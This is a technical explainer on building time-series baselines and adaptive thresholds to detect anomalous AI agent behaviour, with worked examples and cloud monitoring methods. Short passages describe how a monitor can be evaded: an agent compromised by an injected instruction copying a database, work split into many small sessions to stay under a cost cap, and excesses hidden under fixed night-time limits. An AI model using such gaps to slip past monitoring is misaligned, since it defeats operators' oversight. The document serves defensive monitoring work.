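# Time-series baselines and adaptive thresholds for detecting anomalous AI agent behaviour

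## What a behavioural baseline for an AI agent is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by choosing actions, carrying them out through software tools and using the results to choose the next action. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, distinguishes an agent from a bare model by its access to external tools and its ability to plan and execute tasks "in a self-directed fashion". For example, a customer-support agent might read a complaint, look up the order, request a refund from a payment service and write the reply, although no programmer fixed that sequence beforehand. The same agent may need three tool calls for one complaint and thirty for the next, and both can be normal.

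An operator therefore cannot write down the correct number of calls and check against it. Operators usually use a behavioural baseline instead, which is an estimate, based on past records, of what the agent's behaviour should look like now. Monitoring software compares each new observation with the baseline and raises an alarm when the two differ too much.

### From records to a time series

A behavioural baseline is built from telemetry, the time-stamped record of an agent's actions. Its basic unit is the span, one timed step with a start, a duration and a status. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) summarises the OpenTelemetry conventions, which record each agent invocation, model call and tool call as a span, and durations and token usage as metrics (tokens are the word fragments a language model reads and writes). The spans of one run form a trace. *When Agentic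 Executions Fail* (2026), a paper on locating faults from traces, reports that a typical run produces tens to a few hundred spans. One representative run of an agent named SQLAssistant produced 64.

An operator can chart only what the spans record. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a scheme in which a session identifier links all the spans of one task. Each tool call records the tool's name, a call identifier and, optionally, a hash of its arguments, which is a short fingerprint that shows whether two calls had the same arguments without storing them. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, notes in its documentation that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code supplies the model, tool names and call identifiers in the standard form but omits token usage, which the operator has to fill in.

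*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a trace, which is the complete record of a run, from a metric, which is an aggregate over many records, such as cost, latency, success rate or tool usage. Computing a metric for successive equal intervals gives a time series. Tool calls per hour is the number of tool-call spans that start within each hour. The error rate is the number of failed calls divided by the number of all calls. For tokens per task, the operator adds up the tokens of all spans with the same session identifier, then averages these totals over the tasks that finished in that hour. The tool mix lists the share of each hour's calls that went to each tool, and the shares add up to one.

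AWS's customer guidance page *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* adds the number of reasoning iterations, the task completion rate and the escalation rate (how often an agent hands a case on). AWS advises collecting two to four weeks of this data and building a separate baseline for each agent. It says latency and error rate are necessary but not sufficient, because subtle drift appears first in behavioural measures such as tool selection. This is plausible, but AWS gives no measurements to support it.

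Aggregation can discard the order and content of an agent's actions. Fifty runs of 64 spans make 3,200 records in an hour, which the operator may reduce to four numbers. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out problems with the alternatives: a single model call is too small a unit to judge, a full run takes a lot of resources to examine, and a distribution over runs needs more repetitions than production provides. Ratios are also unstable when counts are small. If an agent makes four calls at night and one fails, the error rate is 25%.

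### Baseline, residual and threshold on a small series

Suppose an agent's hourly tool-call counts over ten ordinary working hours are 98, 103, 100, 97, 102, 105, 99, 96, 101 and 99. The simplest baseline is their mean, 100. A residual is the observed value minus the baseline's prediction, so the ten residuals are −2, 3, 0, −3, 2, 5, −1, −4, 1 and −1.

In hour 11 a tool begins to return unusable answers and the agent keeps retrying. The next four hours show 104, 107, 106 and 112 calls, with residuals of 4, 7, 6 and 12. When the alarm comes depends on the threshold, the distance from the baseline beyond which the software raises one:

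| Threshold | False alarms in the ten normal hours | First alarm after the fault begins | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than 4 | 1 (hour 6, 105 calls) | hour 12 | 1 hour |
| more than 8 | 0 | hour 14 | 3 hours |

The false-alarm rate is the share of checks on normal behaviour that raise an alarm, here 10% or zero. The detection delay is the time between the start of a problem and the alarm. Moving the threshold improves one only by worsening the other. To improve both, the operator needs a baseline that leaves smaller residuals when behaviour is normal.

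At a false-alarm rate of 10%, a company that checks four series for each of a hundred agents every hour would get 960 false alarms a day from 9,600 checks. The wider threshold raised no false alarms in ten normal hours, but that sample is too small to prove much. A threshold with a true false-alarm rate of one in four would still raise no alarms in ten normal hours about once in eighteen tries.

The limit of 8 is a static threshold, set by hand. An adaptive threshold is recomputed by the software from data, for instance as three times the standard deviation of recent residuals. Here the standard deviation is about 2.8, so the adaptive threshold is about 8.4 and triggers the same alarm in hour 14. The two thresholds differ more later, when the agent's traffic becomes noisier and the adaptive one rises.

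The baseline can also be frozen or rolling. A frozen baseline is based on an approved period and changes only when somebody decides to change it. A rolling baseline continually adds recent data and drops old data. AWS recommends rolling baselines, with weekly windows for agents still under active development and monthly or longer windows for stable agents. It warns that a baseline frozen at deployment "will eventually flag every day as anomalous". But a rolling baseline also includes data from faulty periods. In the example, the mean of the last ten hours, including the four faulty ones, is already 103.1.

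### Cycles, drift, passing events and deviations

If the same agent's chart climbs from 100 tool calls an hour to 160, the rise could have any of several causes that look the same in the first hour. It may be Monday morning, when customers always write in about the weekend. The operator may have connected a new tool overnight that the agent now consults on every case. Somebody may have uploaded a backlog of old complaints, which will be gone by the afternoon. Or a malicious instruction hidden in a customer's message may have set the agent to copying out the customer database.

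The Monday rise is seasonality, variation that repeats with a known period, and a baseline can account for it. The new tool causes concept drift, a lasting change in what counts as normal. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) defines concept drift as an unforeseeable change in the process that generates the data. It explicitly excludes cycles, so the fact that summers are hotter than winters is "not drift, just part of the concept". After drift, the operator may have to re-baseline, which means discarding the old baseline and learning a new one. Re-baselining after the backlog of complaints would be a mistake, because the agent's behaviour returns to the old normal within hours.

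The copying of the database is a deviation, behaviour that the operator would want stopped or investigated. Deviations are hard to recognise from the series alone because they have no characteristic shape. Data theft at two o'clock every night looks like a cycle after a few weeks. An agent that stays compromised produces a lasting step, like drift, and a single theft produces a temporary change, like the backlog. Waiting to see how the curve develops therefore delays detection and may still not show whether the change is a deviation. Evidence from outside the series is more useful, so AWS advises customers to show anomalies and deployment events on the same dashboard.

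The word "drift" needs some care. Write X for the requests that reach an agent and Y for what the agent does in response. Their joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) · P(X)

The first factor describes how the agent responds to a given request, and a change in it is concept drift in the strict sense. The second describes which requests come in, and a change in it is data drift. Suppose 80% of requests are simple questions that take two tool calls and 20% are refunds that take eight. The average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 calls per task. If refunds grow to half of all requests, the average rises to 5.0 even though the agent handles each type of request as before. If the mix instead stays the same but a new model makes four calls for a simple question and nine for a refund, the average also rises to 5.0. Distinguishing the two cases requires a separate chart for each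 type of request, because calls per simple question stay at two in the first case and double to four in the second.

The distinction comes from research on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, where Y is the correct label and strict concept drift is a change in the world. For someone monitoring an agent, Y is the agent's own behaviour, so a software update can cause strict concept drift. Many researchers call this kind "real" drift and the other kind "virtual" drift. *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Online Machine Learning* (2024) also lists class drift, concept shift and conditional change as names for real drift, and covariate drift, sampling shift and feature change as names for virtual drift. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), a review of attack detection in computer-controlled machinery, applies "concept drift" to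 any change in the joint distribution, which covers both kinds. People who monitor systems often use the term this way too, because either kind can make an old baseline wrong.

The remedies differ, however. *Tackling Virtual and Real Concept Drifts* (2021) notes that when only the inputs have changed, earlier knowledge may still be valid, and learning from scratch discards it. In the refund example, the figures of two and eight calls still hold after the mix shifts, so the operator need only reweight them. AWS distinguishes data drift from concept drift, adds "performance drift" for a decline in output quality, and warns that confusing them leads to the wrong fixes. Data drift and concept drift can't always be separated cleanly. *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Online Machine Learning* observes that a change in the inputs commonly brings a change in the response. For example, the additional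 refunds might be harder ones.

### Three kinds of anomaly

An anomaly is an observation or group of observations that does not fit the rest of the data. Researchers commonly sort anomalies in time series into three kinds, and some methods that detect one kind miss the other two entirely, according to *Anomaly Detection in Univariate Time-series* (2020).

A point anomaly is a value that is unusual in itself, such as 400 tool calls in an hour from an agent that has never made more than 180. A contextual anomaly is within the normal range but unusual for its context. The survey's example is a temperature of 35 °C in Germany, which is ordinary in summer and anomalous in winter. For an agent, it might be 120 calls at three in the morning, when ten are usual. A fixed limit of 180 would not flag those 120 calls. A baseline that accounts for the time of day predicts ten, which leaves a residual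 of 110, so the contextual anomaly becomes a point anomaly in the residuals. This is consistent with *MSAD* (2025), a study of how to choose among detection models, which found that forecasting-based methods are particularly accurate for contextual anomalies.

In a collective anomaly, each value is normal, even for its hour, and only the sequence is unusual. A bank customer who occasionally withdraws $500 attracts no notice, but one who withdraws it every day for a week does. In the worked example, an agent that makes 106 calls every hour for a whole day never crosses the limit of 8. Yet if the baseline is right and the hours are independent, a daily average six calls too high is about ten times the expected standard deviation of that average. CUSUM (cumulative sum) and similar methods detect such anomalies by adding up small excesses. *A Typology of Data Anomalies* (2021) also counts a sudden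 step to a new level as a collective anomaly, and suggests finding it by subtracting each value from the next and looking for an extreme difference. This method would miss a slow climb, which has no single large difference.

Agents produce another kind of collective anomaly that counting actions cannot reveal. Reading a customer file, compressing it and sending an e-mail may each be routine, but all three in a row are alarming.

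The boundaries between the three types are not entirely firm. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) notes that some researchers use "contextual" for short segments and others use it for seasonal points. Knowing the type of anomaly is also not enough to choose a method, since *MSAD* found that different models were most accurate on different series with the same type of anomaly.

### Unusual behaviour and unwanted behaviour

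All of these methods measure how unusual an agent's behaviour is, which only partly determines whether the operator should stop the agent. Refining the baseline cannot fully remove this limitation.

Unusual behaviour is often harmless. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* relays an example about people from a healthcare security leader: an authorised user may access the systems several times in three months and then stay away for six months or a year. A detector that treats a return after a long absence as suspicious will flag this user for doing their job. Conversely, an agent that has sent customer data to the wrong address since its first day has that behaviour in its baseline, so the detector will register an anomaly only if the agent stops. *Towards an Agent Operating System* notes that HTTP 200, the code a web service returns for success, is no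 evidence that an agent acted correctly, and that a stale memory record at step 3 of a run may cause a visible failure only at step 18.

Because real deviations are rare, most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. If the company with 9,600 checks a day cuts its false-alarm rate to one in a thousand, it still gets about 67 false alarms a week. If one real deviation occurs that week and the monitor catches it, only one of about 68 alarms is real. To find it, an investigator needs facts from outside the series: what somebody asked the agent to do, whose permissions it used, and whether the action fitted the assignment.

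### What security teams report

In November 2026 Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural security software, published a survey that asked how well organisations establish what normal behaviour looks like for AI agents. IT Brew reports that it covered 525 cybersecurity professionals from organisations with more than 1,000 employees. 46% said they were "not at all effective". Help Net Security reports that about two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective, which leaves roughly one in seven in between. This split is strange for a skill that ought to come in degrees, and it may reflect different ideas of what a baseline is as much as different abilities.

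Other answers are hard to reconcile. About 87% of respondents said their organisation had mostly or comprehensively put behavioural baselining into operation. They may have been thinking of people, since 76.2% keep baselines for user sign-ins but only about half do so for AI agents. Yet about 72% also said their organisation was better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities, the accounts that software uses, than from people. IT Brew reports another figure for those who had difficulty defining normal agent behaviour, 43.6%, which probably comes from a separate question.

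All of these are self-assessments collected by a company that sells a remedy, so they are weak evidence of how well any baseline works. They are more useful as a record of what practitioners find difficult. Respondents most often named false positives and the problem of defining normal activity as obstacles to wider use. Of those surveyed, 43% expected agents to receive their largest investment in behavioural monitoring over the next two years, compared with 14% for API integrations, the connections through which applications exchange data.

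Some organisations lack the telemetry needed to build a baseline. Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that companies do not have a clear picture of which agents they run. Salt Labs, the research arm of another security vendor, surveyed more than 380 respondents and found that only 12.5% could consistently trace an agent's complete path from instruction to outcome, according to ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*. The security chief of a software company told Abnormal AI's researchers about a 30-second burst of AI activity on a virtual machine. In such a case, a team may see the network traffic but be unable to tell which agent produced it, so they cannot include it in that agent's baseline.

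## Daily and weekly cycles on a production agent platform, and why one fixed limit fails

Engineers at Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment service Alipay, and researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, studied how agents on a large commercial platform behave over time. Their paper, *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026), analyses two weeks of traffic from agents that write and test code, analyse data, do office work and run automated operations. The platform serves open-weight language models on more than 10,000 GPUs, the processors that run the models.

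The trace has three levels. A request is one call to a language model. A task is a piece of work with a single goal, such as testing a program, and may take many requests with tool calls in between. A session is a long-running conversation that holds one or more tasks. The two-week trace contains 11.69 million requests, 1.42 million tasks and 948,400 sessions. These figures describe a sample, and the paper does not explain the sampling method. Ant keeps its total volumes confidential. The sampling matters little for comparing day with night if the rate stayed the same around the clock.

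Requests and active sessions rise during weekday working hours and fall at night and at weekends. On weekday nights, request arrivals fall to 17.6% of their daytime level, but GPU power stays at 80.0% of its daytime level and GPU utilisation falls only from 74.8% to 61.4%. Each series therefore needs its own night-time correction. An operator who reduced the utilisation baseline to 17.6% of its daytime level would expect about 13% utilisation at night and get an alarm on every normal night.

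### What starts the work

Zheng and colleagues divide tasks by what starts them. People start 64.2% of tasks. The other 35.8% are agent-triggered, meaning that an automatic mechanism, such as a timer or an incoming event, starts them. Once started, either kind of task can run through many steps unaided.

Other researchers use similar terms differently. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87% of the model calls in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, are "agent-initiated", meaning that the agent makes them by itself after a person has typed a prompt. By the Ant study's definition, those calls would belong to user-triggered tasks.

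On the Ant platform, user-triggered tasks follow the working day, while agent-triggered tasks are spread more evenly over 24 hours. This suggests that much of the daily cycle comes from people, and the night ratio supports it. Work that runs at a constant rate continues at night, so it can supply at most 17.6% of weekday daytime requests. The other 82.4% or more must come from work that slows or stops in the evening.

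Some automated work also follows office hours. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a measurement study of companies that host open-weight models, found that requests were lowest around 6 to 8 a.m., peaked around 3 to 4 p.m. and levelled off in the evening. It suggests that batch jobs and automated workflows contribute substantially to the weekday peaks. This inference from the shape of the traffic is weaker evidence than the Ant study's trigger labels, but it is plausible, since an agent that processes invoices, for example, has more to do when other companies are sending them.

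Much of the automated work on the Ant platform repeats at short intervals. Zheng and colleagues group repeated runs of the same job and calculate the median gap between starts in each group. Groups with a median gap of 30 minutes or less contain 88.3% of all recurring tasks. The typical gap is 30 minutes when all groups count equally, but 5.5 minutes when they are weighted by their number of tasks.

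A job that starts every 5.5 minutes starts about eleven times an hour. If it runs day and night, a fixed band around eleven may work well, and a missing run deserves as much attention as an extra one. Applying the platform's night ratio to this job would give an expected rate of about two starts an hour, so the normal eleven would look like an anomaly. The operator still has to check whether the job actually runs all night, because a job that runs every five minutes only from nine to six has the same median gap as one that runs every five minutes around the clock.

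The trigger also affects other measures. The median task takes two requests under either trigger, but one user-triggered task in a hundred takes 39 or more, while one agent-triggered task in a hundred takes 16 or more. Commands make up 48.7% of tool calls in user-triggered tasks and 81.5% in agent-triggered ones. Suppose user-triggered tasks make 90% of all tool calls by day and 50% at night. The share of commands would then rise from 52% to 65% every night because the mix of tasks changes, as in the refund example. Separate baselines for the two triggers avoid false alarms from this shift.

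### Weekends, deadlines and longer trends

The daily cycle on the Ant platform is similar in size to the one in Copilot. Liu and colleagues analysed a sample of 13.5 million Copilot sessions from the first week of June 2026 and found daytime peaks of about four to five times the baseline. All the traffic came from the United States. An agent with users worldwide would probably have a shallower cycle, because users in different regions are active at different hours.

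Copilot has fewer sessions at weekends, but each one uses more computation on average. The average session makes roughly 22 to 28 model calls on weekdays and 27 to 33 at weekends, and the text sent to the model grows from 1.2–1.7 million tokens per session to 1.9–2.4 million. A limit on total calls that suits weekdays is therefore too loose at weekends, while a limit on tokens per session may be too tight. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers take on more ambitious work when nobody interrupts them. They also found that users who run long autonomous loops are more active at weekends, so part of the change may come from a different mix of users.

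The kind of work also changes. Anthropic (2026) reports that personal matters rise from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends in its Claude chat and office products. The share also rises at weekends in Claude Code and direct API access, from a lower starting point. Some peaks are tied to particular dates. On 14 April, the day before the US tax filing deadline, tax-related conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A baseline that used only the hour and day of the week would not predict this peak, even though the deadline is known in advance. Anthropic's figures are shares of conversations, so they do not show how much total traffic rose.

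*A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) covers a general language-model platform, not only agents. Daily and weekly cycles persisted throughout the year, but the overall level of use changed. The number of models used per day grew from fewer than 100 to more than 400, then settled somewhat lower. Daily token volume grew quickly early in the year and dropped sharply near the end. Because of these shifts, even a separate limit for each hour of the week would have needed revision.

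Shorter traces can make misleading baselines. In *SMETRIC*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) recorded two clusters serving coding agents between 10:00 and 12:00 on a single day, which they chose as peak hours. Those hours suited their study of scheduling heavy loads, but a baseline built from them would make peak load look normal at any time of day. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 178,799 production sessions in one day, which is too short to reveal a weekly cycle. They found that sessions often wait minutes or even hours between steps, so an agent's silence is poor evidence that it has finished or failed.

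### From the platform to one agent

A platform's daily traffic pattern may not match that of any agent on it. For example, if 1,000 agents each make one call a minute by day, and at night 824 of them stop while the other 176 continue at the same rate, total traffic falls to 17.6% of its daytime level, but no single agent's traffic falls to that level. The right night-time baseline is zero for the 824 agents that stop and one call a minute for the rest.

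The Ant trace has other limitations for monitoring a single agent. It covers only two weeks, so an operator would have just two observations of traffic at 3 a.m. on a Monday, too few to estimate how much that traffic normally varies. The trace also doesn't label sessions as legitimate or unwanted, so an operator could use it to count the alarms a limit would raise, but not to determine how many would be worth investigating.

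With these reservations, the platform's ratio can still show why a fixed limit fails. A hypothetical agent makes 1,000 model calls an hour by day and 176 at night. Its operator has set an alarm at 1,300 calls an hour to leave room for busy days. A fault or an intruder then adds 400 calls in a single hour.

| | 2 p.m. | 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calls | 1,000 | 176 |
| Calls with the extra 400 | 1,400 | 576 |
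| Multiple of the expected load | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Fixed limit of 1,300 | alarm | no alarm |
| Fixed limit of 500 | alarm, as in every normal working hour | alarm |

The extra calls more than triple the load at 3 a.m., but the total is less than half the limit. The excess that can pass unnoticed is the limit minus the expected load, which is 300 calls by day and 1,124 at night. The night load could therefore rise to more than seven times its normal level before the alarm went off.

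Lowering the limit to 500 would detect the 3 a.m. problem but produce 45 false alarms in a normal week of five nine-hour working days. No value in between works, because a limit must be at least 1,000 to avoid false alarms on normal working days, and any such limit would allow at least 824 extra calls at night without an alarm. The operator needs a limit that changes with the hour and the weekday, which cloud monitoring services provide as seasonal bands.

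A fixed lower limit has the same weakness. If the agent breaks at noon and its traffic drops by 80%, to 200 calls an hour, a limit set below normal night-time traffic will not raise an alarm, because 200 is still above the night-time level.

### Heavy tails and "mean plus three standard deviations"

An operator could limit the number of requests in each session instead of the hourly total. This removes the most obvious part of the daily cycle, because a quiet night has fewer sessions but each can still be a normal size. A common rule sets the limit at the mean number of requests per past session plus three standard deviations. If the values follow a normal distribution, about one session in 740 exceeds that limit.

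Session sizes on the Ant platform are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large sessions are much more common than a normal distribution would predict. The median session makes two requests, but the mean is 12.3. One session in twenty makes at least 76 requests, and one in a hundred makes at least 250. The largest 5% of sessions account for 56.1% of all requests, and the largest 10% account for 67.9%.

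Zheng and colleagues report percentiles rather than a standard deviation, so the rule's result has to be estimated. A log-normal curve is a common model for skewed quantities. One with the trace's median and mean has a standard deviation of about 75, which puts the limit at:

12.3 + 3 × 75 ≈ 237 requests

Because one session in a hundred makes at least 250 requests, this limit would flag at least 1% of sessions. That is about 9,500 alarms in two weeks, whereas the operator would expect about 1,280 at the textbook rate. There is little reason to think most of these sessions are deviations. Among the largest 5% of sessions, those with only user-triggered tasks make 80.1% of the requests, so many of the alarms would probably be triggered by people running large jobs.

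The estimate depends on the chosen curve, and the textbook rate does not hold for every distribution. Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that at most 1/(1 + 3²), or 10%, of values lie three or more standard deviations above the mean. The true rate can be anywhere from zero to 10%, depending on the shape of the tail.

The limit is also unstable, because a few huge sessions largely determine the standard deviation. Take a hypothetical record of 1,000 sessions with a mean of 12 requests and a standard deviation of 60, which puts the limit at 192. Adding one runaway session of 5,000 requests raises the mean to 17, the standard deviation to about 169 and the limit to about 523. The next runaway session can then grow to more than twice the old limit before it exceeds the new one.

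Heavy tails also affect hourly totals when an agent has few users. An agent that handles 20 Ant-like sessions an hour makes about 250 requests an hour on average. One session from the top 1% can double that total if it runs within the hour. Such sessions largely average out across the whole platform, so the platform's curve looks much smoother than a single agent's.

Other traces also have long tails. The median Copilot session makes 15 model calls, and the mean is 40.6. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex over roughly eight months. The median session made 25 tool calls, the mean was 101.4, and 1% of sessions made 1,438 or more. In Wang and colleagues' peak-hour traces, a quarter of the sessions used over 80% of the tokens. Some adaptive-threshold methods set the threshold from the tail itself,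 without assuming a bell curve.

### Where a fixed limit works better

A fixed limit is a poor test of whether behaviour is unusual, but it can be the right way to cap losses. If a company can afford to lose $200 on a session, that amount is the same at noon and at 3 a.m., so the operator can set the cap from the budget without a baseline.

In *TraceLab*, the median session cost $0.61 at the providers' list prices, the mean was $9.70, and one session in a hundred cost $178 or more. A cap of $200 per session would therefore have stopped fewer than 1% of the sessions and limited the loss from each one. The developers mostly used the agents for research work, so other companies would need to check their own figures before adopting the same cap.

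Such a cap reveals little about what happens below it. A session could cost 300 times the median and still be under $200. An intruder could also split the work into a hundred sessions at $5 each, so an operator would want a daily cap per agent as well. Stealing customer data may cost less than a dollar in tokens. The cap is still useful for limiting spending.

Forbidden tools need no baseline either. If an agent that answers customers' questions has no reason to change other users' permissions, the correct number of calls that do this is zero at every hour, and one attempt is enough for an alarm. Blocking the call is better still. The rule works from the agent's first day, before any telemetry exists, and unlike a rolling baseline, it does not shift with the agent's later behaviour.

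For irreversible actions, blocking matters more than detection. An alarm an hour after an agent has deleted the only copy of a database is too late. The operator can instead require a person to approve each deletion, or each payment above a fixed amount. Approval takes time, and people who approve hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them, so the list of actions that need approval has to stay short. The operator also has to choose those actions in advance. An agent can still misuse a tool that needs no approval, for example by reading far more customer files than its task requires, and the operator needs a baseline to notice this.

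## Seasonal baselines in cloud monitoring services

Cloud monitoring services set seasonal limits as a band around the expected value and raise an alarm when a measurement falls outside it. AWS recommends using the bands in CloudWatch, its own monitoring service, for agents.

According to AWS's *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection*, CloudWatch trains a model on up to two weeks of a metric's past values. The model accounts for the trend and any hourly, daily or weekly pattern, and CloudWatch retrains it as the metric changes. The operator sets the width of the band of expected values, chooses whether values above it, below it or both raise an alarm, and can exclude periods from the training data. Each model covers one metric and one statistic, so an operator who wants to watch both the average and the 99th percentile of tokens per task needs two models.

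CloudWatch limits the baseline window to two weeks, but AWS itself advises windows of a month or longer for stable agents. An operator who wants a monthly window has to compute the baseline with other software.

AWS describes the calculation only as "statistical and machine learning algorithms". Simpler published methods show how such a band can work.

### An expected value for each hour of the week

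An hour-of-week profile has a separate expected value and limit for each of the 168 hours in a week. To calculate the expected value for Tuesday at 3 a.m., the operator averages the counts from that hour on past Tuesdays.

The agent from the 3 a.m. example makes about 1,000 calls an hour by day. Suppose it made 150, 190, 168 and 196 calls in the 3 a.m. hour on the last four Tuesdays. The mean is 176 and the standard deviation is about 21, so a limit three standard deviations above the mean is 239. The 576 calls that passed under the fixed limit of 1,300 would now raise an alarm.

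The profile gives data from a Tuesday four weeks ago as much weight as data from last Tuesday. If the agent's traffic grows by 5% a week, the average of the last four weeks is about 11% too low, and false alarms will gradually become more frequent. Holt-Winters smoothing corrects this by giving recent data more weight and estimating the trend separately.

### Holt-Winters smoothing and Brutlag's band

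*Aberrant Behavior Detection in Time Series for Network Monitoring* (Brutlag, 2000) adapted Holt-Winters smoothing to monitor the network of WebTV, an internet service with over a million subscribers. WebTV's technicians had thousands of charts to watch and needed a real-time method they could understand without training in statistics.

The starting point is exponential smoothing. Write y for an observed value and ŷ for its forecast. The next forecast is a mixture of the latest observation and the latest forecast:

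ŷ(t+1) = α · y(t) + (1 − α) · ŷ(t)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.3, the latest observation counts for 30% of the forecast, the one before it for 21%, the one before that for 14.7%, and so on. The software has to store only the latest forecast.

Holt-Winters smoothing applies the same idea to three quantities. The level *a* is the series with its cycle removed, the trend *b* is the change in the level per step, and the seasonal coefficient *c* is the number of calls that a particular slot adds to the level or subtracts from it. With hourly data and a weekly cycle there are m = 168 seasonal coefficients. The forecast is their sum:

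ŷ(t+1) = a(t) + b(t) + c(t+1−m)

After each observation, the software updates all three:

a(t) = α · [y(t) − c(t−m)] + (1 − α) · [a(t−1) + b(t−1)]

b(t) = β · [a(t) − a(t−1)] + (1 − β) · b(t−1)

c(t) = γ · [y(t) − a(t)] + (1 − γ) · c(t−m)

The first equation subtracts last week's seasonal coefficient from the new count and moves the level towards the result. The second moves the trend towards the latest change in the level. The third compares the count with the new level and adjusts the coefficient for this hour of the week, which the software next uses a week later.

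Brutlag added a separate measure of spread for each slot, because traffic in his network fluctuated wildly at peak times and hardly at all at 1 a.m. The deviation *d* is a smoothed average of past forecast errors in the same slot, ignoring their sign:

d(t) = γ · |y(t) − ŷ(t)| + (1 − γ) · d(t−m)

The band runs from ŷ(t) − δ · d(t−m) to ŷ(t) + δ · d(t−m). Brutlag recommends a δ between 2 and 3.

The example agent averages about 400 calls an hour over the whole week. Its seasonal coefficient is about +600 in a working hour and −224 at 3 a.m. on Tuesday, and its trend is zero. The forecast for 3 a.m. is therefore 400 + 0 − 224 = 176. If the deviation is 20 at night and 100 by day, a δ of 3 gives these bands:

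| | 2 p.m. | 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 1,000 | 176 |
| Band | 700 to 1,300 | 116 to 236 |
| Calls with the extra 400 | 1,400, alarm | 576, alarm |
| Largest excess without an alarm | 300 | 60 |

The daytime limit matches the old fixed one, but at night the excess that can pass unnoticed falls from 1,124 calls to 60. The band's lower edge also catches drops that a fixed limit misses, such as a fall to 200 calls at noon, which is now far below the band.

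Adding a fixed number of calls for each slot causes errors when the whole load grows. If the agent's number of customers doubles, its night traffic should rise to 352 calls. But once the level has reached 800, the old coefficient gives a forecast of 800 − 224 = 576, so the night-time limit stays too loose for weeks, until the coefficients adjust. A multiplicative version of the method avoids this by multiplying the level by a factor for each slot.

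The operator also has to decide how many values must fall outside the band before an alarm goes off. Brutlag found that alarms on single values often produced many false positives. By default, his extension of the charting program RRDtool required seven violations among the last nine observations. With an observation every five minutes, that is about 35 minutes of abnormal traffic. On an hourly chart it is seven hours, so the extra 400 calls in a single hour would fall outside the band without raising an alarm. An operator who wants to catch short bursts needs shorter intervals or a rule that requires fewer violations.

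*Application of Forecasting Techniques and Control Charts for Traffic Anomaly Detection* gives some independent support for the approach. It tested statistical alarm rules on the forecast errors of Holt-Winters and simpler smoothing, using traffic from an internet provider's backbone network. Detection was good with suitable settings, but whether an anomaly mattered to the operator depended mainly on the metric and the part of the traffic monitored. Brutlag's method is still available in ready-made tools such as the monitoring program Argus, whose documentation, *Aberrant Behavior Detection*, gives one week as the default season.

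### The methods of Dynatrace and New Relic

Dynatrace, another monitoring company, offers two kinds of self-adjusting limit. Dynatrace's *Auto-adaptive thresholds for anomaly detection* describes one without a seasonal pattern. Each day, the software takes every minute of the last seven days and computes

limit = 99th percentile + n × (75th percentile − 25th percentile)

The operator chooses n. By default, the software raises an alarm only if the metric exceeds the limit in any three minutes of a five-minute window. Dynatrace's product page *Auto-Adaptive Threshold Agent* instead gives the threshold as the average of the last seven days. The formula with n is more credible, because many metrics exceed their own average for much of every day.

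This limit suits metrics that shift gradually but works poorly for the example agent. In a normal week, 45 of the 168 hours, or 27%, are working hours. Ignoring random variation, the 99th and 75th percentiles both equal the daytime level of 1,000 calls an hour, and the 25th equals the night level of 176. With n = 1, the limit is 1,000 + 824 = 1,824 calls, which is looser than the fixed limit it was meant to improve on. If the agent's users worked eight-hour days instead, working hours would make up only 24% of the week, so the 75th percentile would drop to 176 and the limit to 1,000.

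Dynatrace's *Best practices for avoiding overalerting* (2026) recommends a seasonal baseline for traffic with daily or weekly patterns. According to Dynatrace's *Seasonal baseline*, this method uses 14 days of minute-by-minute data and quantile regression, which estimates the value that a given share of observations should stay below. The inputs are the time and day, repeating patterns in the data, and the ten most recent data points. The recent points help the expected range adjust to an unusually busy morning, but they may also help it adjust to an attack that has been running for ten minutes.

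Dynatrace falls back on a constant band if the data have too many gaps or outliers, too little variation, or no detectable season. This could easily happen with an agent that works only now and then. The preview shows a message when it does, but an operator who misses it could believe that the night-time limit is tighter than it is.

New Relic's *Anomaly detection* describes a band built from one to four weeks of history, with more weight on recent data. The operator can specify an hourly, daily or weekly season or let the software find one, and sets the band's width in standard deviations of the forecast error. New Relic advises choosing the width from a chart of past errors. In its example, seven standard deviations was too tight for a series of response times, and a limit between 10 and 17 would have fitted better. If forecast errors were normally distributed, an error of even seven standard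 deviations would practically never occur.

CloudWatch users can also define their own band. AWS gives a formula that sets the limits three standard deviations above and below the median, with both statistics calculated over the last 60 minutes. This method needs very little history, but it does not account for daily patterns, so a steep rise at nine o'clock can fall outside the band every working morning. A fault that lasts more than half an hour also begins to shift the median.

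### Two to four observations per slot

AWS recommends two to four weeks of telemetry, so a limit for Tuesday at 3 a.m. is based on two to four observations of that hour. For agents that are still changing, AWS opts for a weekly rolling window, which contains only one observation of that hour, too few to estimate the spread.

The mean of four values may be good enough, but their standard deviation is not. If the counts follow a normal distribution and the weeks are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate. With two values, it runs from 0.45 to 32 times. A limit at the mean plus three estimated standard deviations therefore raises many more false alarms than the textbook rate:

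| Past values used for the limit | Normal checks that raise an alarm | False alarms per 168 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (one slot, two weeks) | 12.3% | 21 |
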